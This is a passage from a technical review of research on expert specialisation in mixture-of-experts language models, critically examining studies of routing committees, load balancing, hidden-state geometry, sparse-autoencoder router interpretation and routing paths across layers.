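In the study's layer-by-layer results, the committee captures a majority of routing mass in 15 of 90 layers, and in none of OLMoE's, although the abstract claims that it "consistently captures the majority of routing mass". The concentration is still considerable. OLMoE's two-member committees hold between 27% and 34% of the weight, compared with the roughly 3% that two of 64 experts would hold if use were even.

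One supporting statistic, the Gini coefficient, is weak evidence for the inference by Wang, Xu and colleagues that larger pools of experts amplify the dominance of a few. The coefficient runs from 0 when all experts receive equal weight to nearly 1 when one expert receives all of it. It averages 0.896 in OLMoE, 0.921 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.947 in Qwen3. If k experts out of E shared all the weight equally, it would be 1 − k/E, which is 0.875, 0.906 and 0.938 for these models. The measured increase from OLMoE to Qwen3 is no larger than the increase in these calculated values.

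The evidence that domains share experts is the overlap between their top-k sets, which averages about 0.87 in all three models. Overlap is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of eight that differ in one member score 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs of domains had nearly the same top experts.

The last token probably explains much of this. Multiple-choice prompts commonly end the same way whatever the subject, for instance with "Answer:", and the model is then about to produce a letter. Routing at that token may reflect the exam's format more than its content. That would reconcile the result with *DBES*, where the counts for Qwen3-30B covered each full generated answer.

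A second dataset gives some support to this reading. Wang, Xu and colleagues applied their method to web text in ten languages, which they sorted into four groups, and again found small committees of experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These committees received between 12% and 66% of the weight. The researchers conclude that committees do not depend on multiple-choice questions. Committees may form without such questions, but their membership changes with the kind of text. The study lists committees for 14 layers on both kinds of text. The two committees share no members in six of those layers and are identical in only one. An expert can therefore be in the committee across all nine exam domains but not on web text.

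Committee membership also depends on k. In OLMoE, lowering k from 8 to 6 kept only 39% of the original members, and raising it to 12 kept fewer than 30%.

The researchers also list the tokens that go to committee members across domains, including "which", "suppose", "the" and question marks. Technical terms spread over many experts. The researchers describe the committee as a controller of reasoning and syntax, but the routing of question words is limited evidence for that. When they blocked the committee in single layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the three layers they highlight. They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with blocking other experts, so the drop does not yet show that the committee differs from them.

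### Why similar hidden states get similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a reason for both the differences between domains and the sharing. The router computes its scores by multiplying a token's hidden state h by a matrix P that has one row per expert. For two tokens i and j, the difference in scores is

P·hᵢ − P·hⱼ = P·(hᵢ − hⱼ)

If the hidden states are nearly the same, the right-hand side is small and the scores are nearly the same too. Their first proposition makes this more precise by using the fact that hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. Let Π be the projection that keeps the r directions in which a sample of hidden states is largest. Then

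‖P·hᵢ − P·hⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The proof separates the difference between the hidden states into the part that Π keeps and the part it discards, then applies the triangle inequality. ‖PΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector in the main directions. The final term covers the remaining directions, and the researchers argue that it is negligible when most of the variation lies in the main ones.

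The relationship was checked in the middle layer of five models, using every pair of tokens in 16 sequences of web text. Plotted against each other, the distances between hidden states and the distances between scores form a triangle. Tokens with similar hidden states have similar scores, but tokens with very different hidden states can have either similar or different scores.

The second half of that finding contradicts the abstract, which calls hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. The body of the paper supports only sufficiency. Suppose hidden states have three coordinates, and expert A's score is the first and expert B's is the second. The states (2, 1, 0) and (2.1, 1, 0) are close together and get almost the same scores. The states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) get identical scores even though they are far apart, so similarity isn't necessary.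 With 64 experts and hidden states of 2,048 dimensions, there are at least 1,984 independent directions in which a hidden state can change without affecting the router's scores. Similarity would be necessary if it were measured only in the directions that affect the scores, but then it would just mean that the scores are similar.

Sufficiency also needs a qualification. The proposition is about scores, and under top-k routing a tiny difference in scores can determine which of two nearly tied experts is chosen. An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that this is common. The researchers kept only the 1,200 largest of 2,048 directions in the hidden states of 50,000 tokens. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the only model for which they report the comparison, the removed directions contribute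 almost nothing to the distance between hidden states. Differences that barely affect this distance can therefore still change which lower-ranked experts run.

The relationship also holds for whole texts. The researchers compared 100 sequences of web text and 100 of mathematical text, averaging the hidden states in each sequence and counting its expert selections. Sequences with similar average hidden states had similar expert use in all five models. Pairs from different datasets tended to have less similar hidden states than pairs from the same dataset. The researchers say this explains the specialisation by domain found in earlier reports.

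### What load balancing teaches the router to ignore

The second proposition concerns what hidden states have in common. Write each one as

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

where μ is a direction that all the tokens share and the ξᵢ are individual differences that average to zero. Left alone, μ would push every token towards the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick consider a simplified load-balancing loss, the squared distance between the average gate weights and perfectly even ones. For small scores z, the softmax is approximately linear:

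softmax(z) ≈ 1/E + (z − z̄)/E

where E is the number of experts and z̄ is the average score. Averaging over tokens cancels the ξᵢ and leaves

loss ≈ ‖Pμ − mean(Pμ)‖² / E²

The load-balancing loss is smallest when μ adds the same amount to every expert's score, which leaves the gate weights unchanged. Load balancing therefore pushes the router to ignore what the tokens share and route them by their differences.

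Which directions count as shared depends on the tokens over which training balances the load. In a batch that contains only mathematics, everything that marks a text as mathematical belongs to μ, and the loss discourages the router from using it. In a varied batch, the same information is part of ξ and remains available. This fits the results in *Demons in the Detail* and in Falke and colleagues' testbed, where balancing over more varied tokens produced more specialisation. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain it slightly differently, saying that the shared direction keeps changing in small batches, which prevents the router from settling on informative directions.

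The proposition assumes small scores and a router trained only to balance, so the researchers expect real routers to shrink the shared direction without eliminating it. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a load-balancing loss, the hidden states within a sequence become more alike with depth. After layer 11, the router's outputs do not show the same increase in similarity, and the router responds weakly to the main shared direction. Trinity-Mini-Base, which balances its experts without such a loss, does not suppress this direction. The same contrast appears between DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, which share an architecture.

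The models trained without the loss also used a different optimiser, Muon instead of AdamW, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the loss. In Trinity, the hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress. The researchers did not train two models that differ only in the loss, which would settle the matter.

### The same word in different contexts

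A token's hidden state depends on the token itself and on the text before it. OpenMoE (2024), an early open project, reported that routing depends mostly on the token itself, a pattern it called context-independent specialisation. If that were generally true, differences in expert use between domains would reflect little more than differences in vocabulary.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick dispute OpenMoE's result, which they believe came from insufficient training. They gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in everyday and programming contexts, and a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. The selected experts overlapped heavily between contexts in the first layer, but less in later layers.

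One word and one sentence in one model are weak evidence, and nobody has tested the explanation by tracking how a model routes the same words during training. The first-layer result agrees with OpenMoE, so part of the disagreement may be about depth. Another of their experiments gives their case some support. Shuffling or reversing the tokens in a sequence lowered the router's average top probability, even though the vocabulary stayed the same. Token order therefore affects routing, although the router may still select the same experts when its top probability is lower.

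### Reading a question and writing an answer

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested whether two solutions to the same problem use the same experts, as one might expect if hidden states determine expert use and topic shapes hidden states. They took 30 questions from a mathematics competition, with solutions written by 60 models, and ran the solutions through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounts for 80% of selections. To compare two solutions, they divided the number of experts in both sets by the number in either set.

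Solutions to the same question written by different models overlapped by about 60%. Solutions to different questions written by the same model overlapped about as much, and repeated solutions by the same model to the same question overlapped considerably more. Which model wrote the text therefore made roughly as much difference as the question.

The abstract describes the finding more strongly, as an overlap "no higher than between entirely different questions", but that comparison kept the author the same. Testing whether sharing a question makes expert use more alike requires comparing different authors on the same question with different authors on different questions, and the reported comparisons do not include the second case. If the overlap in that case were 45%, the question would have a considerable effect on expert use.

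The 60% overlap is also hard to judge without knowing the size of the sets. If all experts were used equally, it would take 80% of them to account for 80% of selections, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 0.8/(2 − 0.8), or 67%. Real use is uneven, which makes the sets smaller and lowers the overlap expected by chance, but by an unknown amount. All 30 questions are mathematical, so the experiment covers differences within one domain and does not show whether mathematics and law use different experts.

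The other two experiments measure expert use separately on the prompt and the answer. In the first, the researchers gave Ling-mini, a model tuned to follow instructions, pairs of related requests: two concepts explained in the same style, one concept explained in plain and in mathematical language, and competition problems to solve in different languages. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. During generation, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and nothing in the prompts indicated which pairs would diverge. Expert counts on prompts therefore cannot replace counts on answers, though the result is less surprising if the paired prompts share most of their wording.

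In a second comparison, gpt-oss-20b processed a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. In the deeper layers, the model used almost exactly the same experts for both texts. Once it began to answer the exam question, its expert use moved away from that pattern.

To test how general this was, the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last layers, choosing those used most on a single paragraph they had written. Doing this in the last two layers raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10% across four topics. It raised the error on generated answers substantially, so the answers needed experts that the prompts hardly used.

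Their explanation is that the deepest layers represent what the model is about to produce. Gpt-oss-20b opens its reasoning with much the same words whatever the request, so its final hidden states are alike even for very different prompts. They found no comparable collapse in an instruction-tuned ERNIE 4.5 model that does not produce a reasoning chain. This matters for the Standing Committee study, which by default measured routing at the end of the prompt, where a common answer format would make domains look alike.

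### Whether geometry carries the domain

Geometry and domain expertise are compatible, although the paper's title contrasts them. If hidden states for legal and medical text lie in different regions, a linear router can send them to different experts, and the first proposition then explains how specialisation by domain arises. The paper's comparison of web text with mathematics is an example. The argument does undermine the inference from "this expert receives medical text" to "this expert holds medical knowledge", because an expert can receive medical text whatever it computes.

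Within a layer, the router's scores depend only on the hidden state, so the hidden state necessarily accounts for them, whether or not the router is linear. Linearity adds only that the scores change smoothly as the hidden state changes. What the hidden states represent remains an open question, and the researchers acknowledge this when they conclude that understanding specialisation is at least as hard as understanding hidden states.

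They also describe specialisation as a property of the representation space and not of the routing, which seems too strong. Training determines which few of the thousands of available directions the router uses, and the experts' outputs in one layer help to form the hidden states in the next. However, Ternovtsii and Bilak's models lost little accuracy with a router whose expert positions were random and fixed, which suggests that the hidden states contain a good deal of useful structure that almost any router can use.

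Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, examined how cleanly experts divide the space of hidden states. For each expert in six models, they found the 128 main directions of the hidden states that the router sends it. These sets of directions differed between experts about as much as small neighbourhoods within one expert's inputs differed from that expert's overall set, so the experts do not have separate sets of directions. The selected experts' directions still fitted a token better than those of other experts with similar loads, which typically left about 1.28 times as much of the hidden state unexplained. Some of that advantage is built in, because the researchers derived each expert's directions from the tokens it receives. These results suggest that experts receive inputs from overlapping but distinguishable regions of the space, which would produce moderate differences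 between domains and few experts exclusive to one domain.

The best evidence that those preferences follow domain comes from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They examined individual neurons in the experts of six models, using mathematics, medicine, code, chat and Chinese text. They scored each neuron in each domain by how much it contributed to the layer's output, including its expert's gate weight. Using half of the documents, they identified experts with a disproportionate share of a domain's highest-scoring neurons. On the other half, those experts' combined share of selections was 3.7 to 26 percentage points higher in their own domain than in the others.

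The score includes the gate weight, so some agreement between neurons and routing is automatic. Zhou and colleagues therefore divided each score by the number of times the router selected the expert. The typical correlation between an expert's share of a domain's neurons and its routing preference stayed positive in all six models, but its range across them fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38. They also repeated the neuron comparison on tokens that occur in every domain. The domains still differed by nearly as much, so vocabulary alone does not explain the gap. Because this comparison weights neurons by routing, it is less direct evidence about the router than a comparison of selections alone would be.

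### Other differences between domains

Texts from two domains differ in more than subject, and each difference can change how many tokens each expert receives. One difference is the mix of tokens. If the router tends to send digits to one expert, that expert will receive more tokens from a text with more digits, even if the topic has no effect on routing. Zhou and colleagues counted only tokens that all the domains share, which removes most of this effect, although the same token can still play different roles in different texts.

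Text length affects comparisons of expert use between domains because hidden states accumulate context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick repeated input texts up to 12 times and found that expert use on unrelated texts became steadily more alike, because repetition strengthened the shared direction in the hidden states. Repetition is an extreme form of length, so the result does not show how much expert use converges across ordinary long documents. Short samples, by contrast, make domains look more distinct than they are, because small counts differ by chance. In the Standing Committee study's web text, average lengths ranged from 349 tokens for the group containing English and Russian to 468 for Arabic.

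Token position can matter even more. The first token of a sequence often has an abnormally large hidden state, and it appears as an outlier in the five-model comparison. The last token of a prompt reflects the answer the model is about to give. Averaging over all tokens and reading only the last one can lead to completely different conclusions about the same model, as the results on Qwen3-30B suggest.

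Prompt templates add the same tokens to every text, which makes domains look more alike. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed the chat template from gpt-oss-20b's input, the collapse in its deeper layers weakened. Task format also has an effect. Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice and free-response versions of the same content and found that the sets of important neurons overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with 61% to 67% between samples in the same format. If a benchmark tests medicine with multiple-choice questions and code with programming tasks, this effect of format would look like a difference between domains.

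A better-controlled comparison would put the same tokens at the same positions, in the same template, and vary only the subject of the text before them. The "apple" test comes close to this design, and running it on thousands of words and several models would require only forward passes.

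## Which features of the input decide the routing

In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the "apple" test, which compared one word in two settings. They used 1,000 sentence pairs from Words-in-Context, a dataset in which both sentences of a pair contain the same word, in either the same sense or different senses. They compared DeepSeek-R1, whose router picks 8 of 256 experts per token, with two Mixtral models, whose routers pick 2 of 8. If routers responded only to the token itself, the word's two uses would share as many experts in different-sense pairs as in same-sense pairs.

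### One word in two senses

Each prompt asked the model to define the word and then supplied a stock opening line of reasoning that ends with it. The word therefore had the same immediate surroundings every time, and only the sentence further back differed. To compare models with different numbers of experts, Olson and colleagues corrected the overlap for chance:

overlap score = (shared − expected) / (k − expected), where expected = k²/N

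Here k is the number of experts per token and N is the number of experts in the layer. Two tokens that share 4 of 8 experts in DeepSeek-R1 score (4 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or 0.48. Two tokens that share 1 of 2 experts in Mixtral score (1 − 0.5)/(2 − 0.5), or 0.33.

Word sense affects which experts run but is far from determining the choice. In all three models, same-sense pairs shared more experts than different-sense pairs, and the gap was widest in the middle layers. The t-statistics were 12.1 for DeepSeek-R1, 11.1 for the larger Mixtral and 7.8 for the smaller one. If half the pairs were of each kind, the gaps were about 0.77, 0.70 and 0.49 standard deviations. A random same-sense pair would then share more experts than a random different-sense pair about 71%, 69% and 64% of the time (50% would mean no effect).

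Olson and colleagues suggest that the effect emerges with scale. The evidence is thin because, as they acknowledge, DeepSeek-R1 is not only larger than Mixtral but also has 32 times as many experts per layer and a different training history.

Two sentences that use "bank" in different senses usually differ in topic too, so the router could be following the topic. The published version of the study, *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025), rules this out with an added experiment that replaces the word with one close or distant in meaning and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. Expert overlap again followed meaning, and the effect was statistically significant. We would expect this if words with similar meanings have similar hidden states.

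The effect can be much larger in individual cases. In a small model with their own router design, Ternovtsii and Bilak found that 86% of the experts selected for "bank" differed between a river context and a financial one. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) reports that token identity dominates routing in the input layers but not in the middle ones, which fits the "apple" result.

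### From chosen features to discovered ones

Word sense is a property that the researchers picked in advance. A sparse autoencoder offers a way to look for relevant properties without a list. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero:

z = TopK(W_enc · (x − b) + c), x̂ = W_dec · z + b

Here x is the hidden state, x̂ the reconstruction, and b and c are learned offsets. TopK keeps only the largest entries of the list z. In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden state has 2,880 coordinates, while the autoencoder's list has 131,072 entries, of which 64 or 128 are active on a token. Researchers call each entry a feature and name it by reading the passages on which it is most active.

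Olson and colleagues trained such an autoencoder on hidden states from DeepSeek-R1 playing a science game. They found that tokens that activate the same feature tend to go to the same few experts, and concluded that experts specialise by thought process. But their tables also show the same experts for different features, which casts doubt on this conclusion. All seven tokens listed for a feature chosen for the word "hypothesis" have the same top five experts (11, 15, 81, 89 and 90), and so do five of the ten tokens listed for a feature chosen for "consider". These experts may be used heavily throughout the game, and a comparison with randomly chosen tokens would show whether they are.

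Text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert must receive many of them. Lasy and colleagues built their RouterInterp method around the question of whether the features that lead to one expert are related. They call it domain specialisation if the features belong together, as anatomy, diseases and surgery do, and superposed specialisation if they are largely unrelated. One expert they describe responds to C and C++ preprocessor directives and also to spices and herbs.

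They give two reasons to expect the second arrangement. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert's neurons with little interference, whereas related topics would compete for them. Load balancing over small batches may also send related topics to different experts, as it did with the eight languages in Falke and colleagues' testbed.

RouterInterp describes an expert in three steps:

1. Estimate, from gradients, how much removing each feature would change whether the router selects the expert, and keep the 45 features with the largest effect. No feature may belong to more than one expert.
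2. For each feature, collect passages where it is active and the token goes to the expert, and passages where it is active but the token goes elsewhere.
3. Give both sets to a language model, which writes one description of when the router selects the expert.

The contrast in the second step matters because a feature can be active on many tokens that are never routed to the expert. The language model has to find what the routed tokens have that these tokens lack.

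### How many themes an expert covers

To test the two hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 most predictive features of each expert, generated a short explanation of each feature, and grouped the explanations by meaning into about 50 clusters. They counted how many clusters each expert's features fell into. The domain hypothesis, as they state it, predicts one cluster per expert. The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Twenty features assigned at random to 50 equally large clusters would fall into 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6, clusters on average.

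A typical expert responds to features from many clusters, though apparently fewer than expected by chance. Lasy and colleagues take this as support for superposed specialisation with some remaining coherence. Several choices in their method affect how strongly the results support that interpretation.

With about 50 clusters, anatomy and diseases may well fall in different ones, and an expert devoted to medicine would then score well above 1. A prediction of exactly 1 is also too strict for gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer. If the selected features cover all 50 clusters, the average would be at least 50/32, or about 1.6, even if each cluster went to only one expert. The rule that no feature may belong to two experts could raise the count further, because when a feature is assigned to one expert, a less typical feature has to take its place on the other's list.

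The count also doesn't measure how evenly the features are spread across clusters, so an average of 11 could come from even or uneven spreads. An expert with ten features in one cluster and ten more in ten separate clusters scores 11, as does an expert whose features are spread almost evenly over 11 clusters. Half of the first expert's features share a theme, and the entropy formula gives it an effective number of only 6.3 clusters.

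The chance figure of 16.6 clusters errs in the other direction because it assumes clusters of equal size. If 5 of the 50 clusters held 60% of the features, random assignment would give about 12, and little of the apparent coherence would remain. Shuffling the features among the experts and counting again would give a fair baseline. Even so, it is hard to see how these choices could make an expert with one theme appear to have eleven. The test is therefore good evidence against experts with a single narrow domain, but weaker evidence against experts with one main domain and several minor ones.

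### What the descriptions leave unexplained

Lasy and colleagues scored each description by giving it to another language model along with 100 passages, 15 of which contained tokens routed to the expert, and asking the model to identify those 15. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged passages that were among the 15) and recall (the share of the 15 that the model flagged).

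| Basis of the prediction for gpt-oss-20b | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 0.26 |
| List of the 100 tokens that most often go to the expert | 0.30 |
| Description based on passages where the expert's output is largest | 0.38 |
| Description based on passages that go to the expert | 0.42 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 |

On OLMoE, RouterInterp scored 0.60 and the token list 0.34. Some of this large improvement comes from having a language model read and summarise whole passages. A language model doing this without the sparse features scored 0.42, which is the fairer baseline.

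A score of 0.49 still leaves a lot unexplained. In one of the two gpt-oss versions, precision averaged 0.47 and recall 0.64. At those rates, if 15 of 100 passages were correct, the model would find about 10 of them and wrongly select about 11 others. The task is also easier than predicting the routing of each token, because the wrong passages are ones in which no token goes to the expert. If selections were independent and each expert received an eighth of the tokens, only 7% of 20-token passages would have no token routed to a given expert.

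Some of the loss probably occurs when the features are described in words, since the features themselves predicted gpt-oss-20b's routing with an F1 of 0.73, although on a different task. Some also comes from the autoencoder, which in layer 16 failed to capture about a fifth of the variation in the hidden states. Any information the router uses from that fifth is missing from the descriptions.

The 0.38 in the table comes from the method of *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), which argues for treating whole experts as interpretable units with fine-grained tasks and reported scores above 0.8 for most experts. However, the correct answer was "yes" for half of its test passages, so answering "yes" every time would score 0.67, and it drew the passages from those that activate the expert most strongly. Both findings could be right, since an expert may look coherent on the passages that activate it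 most strongly and miscellaneous over everything it receives. Experts' outputs may also be more coherent than the inputs that lead to their selection. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found mostly recognisable subfields in expert outputs.

Researchers can also use sparse features to track specialisation over time. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* introduces a Semantic Specialization Index for this purpose. The index does not rise steadily during training or keep increasing as models improve. The study suggests that there is an optimal degree of specialisation, so a higher index need not mean a better model.

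### One rise, several possible causes

If an expert responds to unrelated features, a researcher cannot tell from a rise in its use which of them became more common. Suppose that preprocessor directives and herbs each make up 1% of the tokens in a corpus, and that the expert for directives and herbs receives 60% of each. Those tokens make up 1.2% of the corpus. If the figure doubles to 2.4% in a new corpus, the share of directives may have tripled, the share of herbs may have tripled, or both shares may have doubled. A researcher who had labelled the expert "C code" would conclude that the new corpus contained more code, even if the increase came from recipes.

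Even an expert that cleanly represents one feature can be a poor indicator that the input contains that feature. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) trained 100 toy models, each with ten experts, on inputs composed of 100 possible features. Under a standard initialisation, 387 of the 1,000 experts represented exactly one feature without mixing it with others. The gate selected these experts on 9.6% of all inputs, 17.9% of inputs that contained their feature along with others, and 67.2% of inputs that contained only their feature. By Bayes' rule, when other features may also be present, the selection of such an expert makes its feature only about 1.9 times as probable as before. Real text is closer to this case, with many features present at once. Lasy and colleagues add that an expert can represent a feature cleanly and still receive unrelated inputs.

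Several experts together are more informative than one. Suppose a second expert responds to herbs and to medical conditions. If the use of both experts rises on the same tokens, herbs are the most likely explanation, because both experts respond to them.

### Paths through the layers

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, apply this idea across layers. They accept that single experts are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, but argue that the sequence of experts a token passes through is coherent. Their argument begins with the part of the hidden state that the router can read. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same directions as the rows of P, the matrix by which the router multiplies the hidden state h, then

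h_visible = V·Vᵀ·h and h_blind = h − h_visible

The scores depend only on the visible part, because P·h_blind is zero. In the earlier example, with states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50), the third coordinate is the blind part. In gpt-oss-20b, the visible part spans at most 32 of the 2,880 dimensions. The selected experts process both parts.

Ye and colleagues made this split in six models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4.5-Air, OLMoE, Granite-4-Tiny and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict the top-ranked expert from each part. Probes on the visible part predicted the current layer's expert with about 99% accuracy, as expected because that part determines the choice, but the next layer's with only about 35%. Probes on the blind part predicted the next layer's expert with roughly 65% to 75% accuracy. They also predicted the current layer's expert about 67% of the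 time, although the blind part cannot influence that choice, so a feature that predicts routing well may not help cause it.

Ye and colleagues also report that routing depends mostly on the coordinates with the largest values. Probes given only the largest 2% of coordinates predicted the top expert with 31% to 78% accuracy in the layers they list, compared with 1% to 6% for probes given a random 2%. They call these coordinates causally sufficient for routing, but a probe can also succeed when the coordinates are merely correlated with the router's choice. Zeroing the other coordinates and rerunning the router would test sufficiency directly.

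They also found much more information about language, token identity and position in the blind part than in the visible part, especially in the middle layers, and concluded that routing in those layers bypasses such surface features. But the blind part has thousands of dimensions and the visible part has at most 128, so one would expect the blind part to hold more information about almost anything. It would be better to compare the visible part with a random subspace of the same size.

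Size also complicates their claim that the routing signal "rotates" from layer to layer. The visible part changes much more between adjacent layers than the blind part. But even if the hidden state did not change at all, and two 32-expert routers read random directions, the cosine similarity would be about 0.01 (32/2,880) between the visible parts and about 0.99 between the blind parts. The measurements show that successive routers read different directions, as the argument about paths requires, but not that the model rewrites the signal.

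Ye and colleagues recorded the top-ranked expert in each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text, then grouped tokens that took the same path through these experts. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese term for blood lipids and the Spanish "grasa" (fat). They report thousands of similarly coherent groups but don't say what share of tokens belongs to such groups.

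Some coherence among tokens that share a path is inevitable, because nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, and even crude sortings produce narrow groups when nine are combined. To find out what the visible part contributes, Ye and colleagues clustered tokens separately by the visible part, the blind part and the whole hidden state, again across layers 8 to 16. At least 95% of the sampled clusters were interpretable in all three cases, but the variety of words differed. Ten tokens from a cluster included on average 4.3 distinct words for the visible part, 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole state.

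The abstract describes the visible clusters as "substantially more monosemantic" than those of the full state, but these figures show that they are equally interpretable and more varied. This is still useful because clusters that group different words for one idea reflect meaning more closely than clusters that repeat one word. Here too, a comparison with a random subspace of the same size would show how much of the variety comes from discarding detail.

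Qwen3-30B-A3B routed 500 colons along visibly different paths depending on whether they marked a type in program code, introduced a list or separated hours from minutes. The token was always the same, so its identity cannot explain the difference. But its role and its surroundings changed together, since type annotations occur only in code, so the example does not show which of the two affected the routing.

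Research on multilingual models gives some independent support for the cross-language groups. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality* describes earlier work in which models used different experts for different languages in shallow and deep layers but shared experts across languages in the middle layers, where Ye and colleagues looked for paths. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) adds that when a model doesn't understand a language, such as Bambara, it doesn't use experts similar to those it uses for its best languages. Shared routing thus seems to depend on how well the model understands the text.

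### Where the router's scores come from

The visible part of a hidden state has a history, because every earlier layer has added something to it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, use this to trace routing back to its sources. In a transformer, the hidden state at the router is the sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector), the outputs of all attention layers so far, which bring in information from other tokens, and the outputs of all earlier mixture layers. The model rescales the sum by a common factor before the router reads it. An expert's score is therefore a sum too:

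score = part from the embedding + parts from attention layers + parts from earlier mixture layers

The parts from mixture layers can be split further into contributions from single experts. Li and colleagues measure a component's influence by the variance of the scores it gives to the experts of a layer. Suppose the embedding adds (1, 1, 1) to the scores of three experts, attention adds (0.5, 0, −0.5) and an earlier expert adds (−1, 2, −1). The totals are (0.5, 3, −0.5), so the second expert scores highest. The variances are 0 for the embedding, 0.17 for attention and 2 for the earlier expert. Leaving out the embedding would not change the routing, while leaving out the earlier expert would give the first expert the highest score.

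They applied the method to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, using the first 32 tokens of web texts. The embedding strongly influenced routing in the first two mixture layers of OLMoE, but its influence then fell quickly. The scores it contributed clustered by part of speech, most clearly for function words such as prepositions. In later layers, the outputs of earlier mixture layers usually had more influence than attention outputs. This agrees with the word-sense and colon results, in which context mattered more beyond the first layers. The attention layers must still bring that context in, but much of it may reach later routers only after experts have processed it.

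The variance of a component's contribution across experts can be high even when the contribution does not depend on the input. If a component added (2, 0, −2) to the scores of three experts on every token, the variance would be 2.67, yet the component would favour the same expert for code and poetry. Explaining why two inputs go to different experts requires knowing how a component's contribution changes from token to token. Large contributions from different components can also cancel each other.

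A few experts had an outsized influence on later routing. In OLMoE, the variance due to expert 9 in layer 1 peaked around layer 6 and remained large afterwards. Li and colleagues checked this by setting the score contributions of each layer-1 expert to zero in turn and measuring how far the top-ranked experts in layers 5, 10 and 15 moved in the ranking. Expert 9 had by far the largest effect in all three layers, and the others barely changed the order. They also found that expert 9 controls the activation of expert 14 in layer 4, and that the strong effect on later layers requires both experts.

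Shifts in expert use at different depths are therefore not independent evidence. If a new kind of text changes how often an early expert like this one runs, the counts in many later layers may shift too, and a researcher who tallies the layers separately would count one cause many times.

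## What the experts themselves compute

Two experts can process the same inputs differently, or process different inputs in the same way. The function claim is about what experts do, so testing it requires measuring their outputs. *Beyond Routing* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, 2026) points out that researchers have studied specialisation almost entirely through the gate, and it measures the gate and the experts separately in the same models.

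### Every image through every expert

Tangtartharakul and Storrs trained image models with 4, 8 and 16 experts, using ten random seeds for each size. They made the experts narrower as the number grew, so every model had about 46 million parameters. In each model, three shared blocks of a convolutional network, a standard design for images, first process each photograph. A gate then picks two experts to process the result further, and the model adds their output vectors in proportion to their gate weights. Training used no category labels and rewarded the model for giving similar outputs to two altered copies of the same picture and different outputs to different pictures.

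The usual analysis of routing suggested that experts specialise by category. In a test on 8,000 pictures from ten classes, individual experts tended to receive pictures of either mostly animate or mostly inanimate things. The three pictures with an expert's highest gate scores often came from a single class. These results alone might suggest that the model has one expert for trucks and another for birds.

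Tangtartharakul and Storrs then bypassed the gate, sent every picture through every expert and recorded the length of each output vector. They took an expert to be tuned to the pictures that produced its longest outputs, much as neuroscientists look for the stimulus that most excites a brain cell. A longer output vector changes the sum of the experts' outputs more. If two experts have equal gate weights but outputs of length 1 and 3, the second contributes three times as much, a difference that a utilisation rate does not measure.

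One expert produced its longest outputs for test pictures of deer. Tangtartharakul and Storrs repeated the test on THINGS, a collection of about 26,000 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. There, the same expert responded most to grainy pictures with a lot of fine detail, a quality the deer pictures shared. It had seemed to respond to deer because the first test had only ten classes.

THINGS also comes with 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern", which summarise about 4.7 million human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. Tangtartharakul and Storrs used these dimensions to predict each expert's gate score and output length for one picture of each kind of object. The table gives the three dimensions with the largest coefficients in a four-expert model, and r², the share of variation that the dimensions explain.

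| Expert | Gate score | r² | Output length | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | House-related, electronics, metallic | 0.48 | Electronics, black, transport | 0.14 |
| 1 | Animal-related, powdery or earthy, food | 0.53 | Fine-grained pattern, repetitive or spiky, animal-related | 0.13 |
| 2 | House-related, transport, electronics | 0.54 | Transport, long or thin, electronics | 0.20 |
| 3 | Animal-related, food, body parts | 0.42 | Animal-related, body parts, flying or sky | 0.14 |

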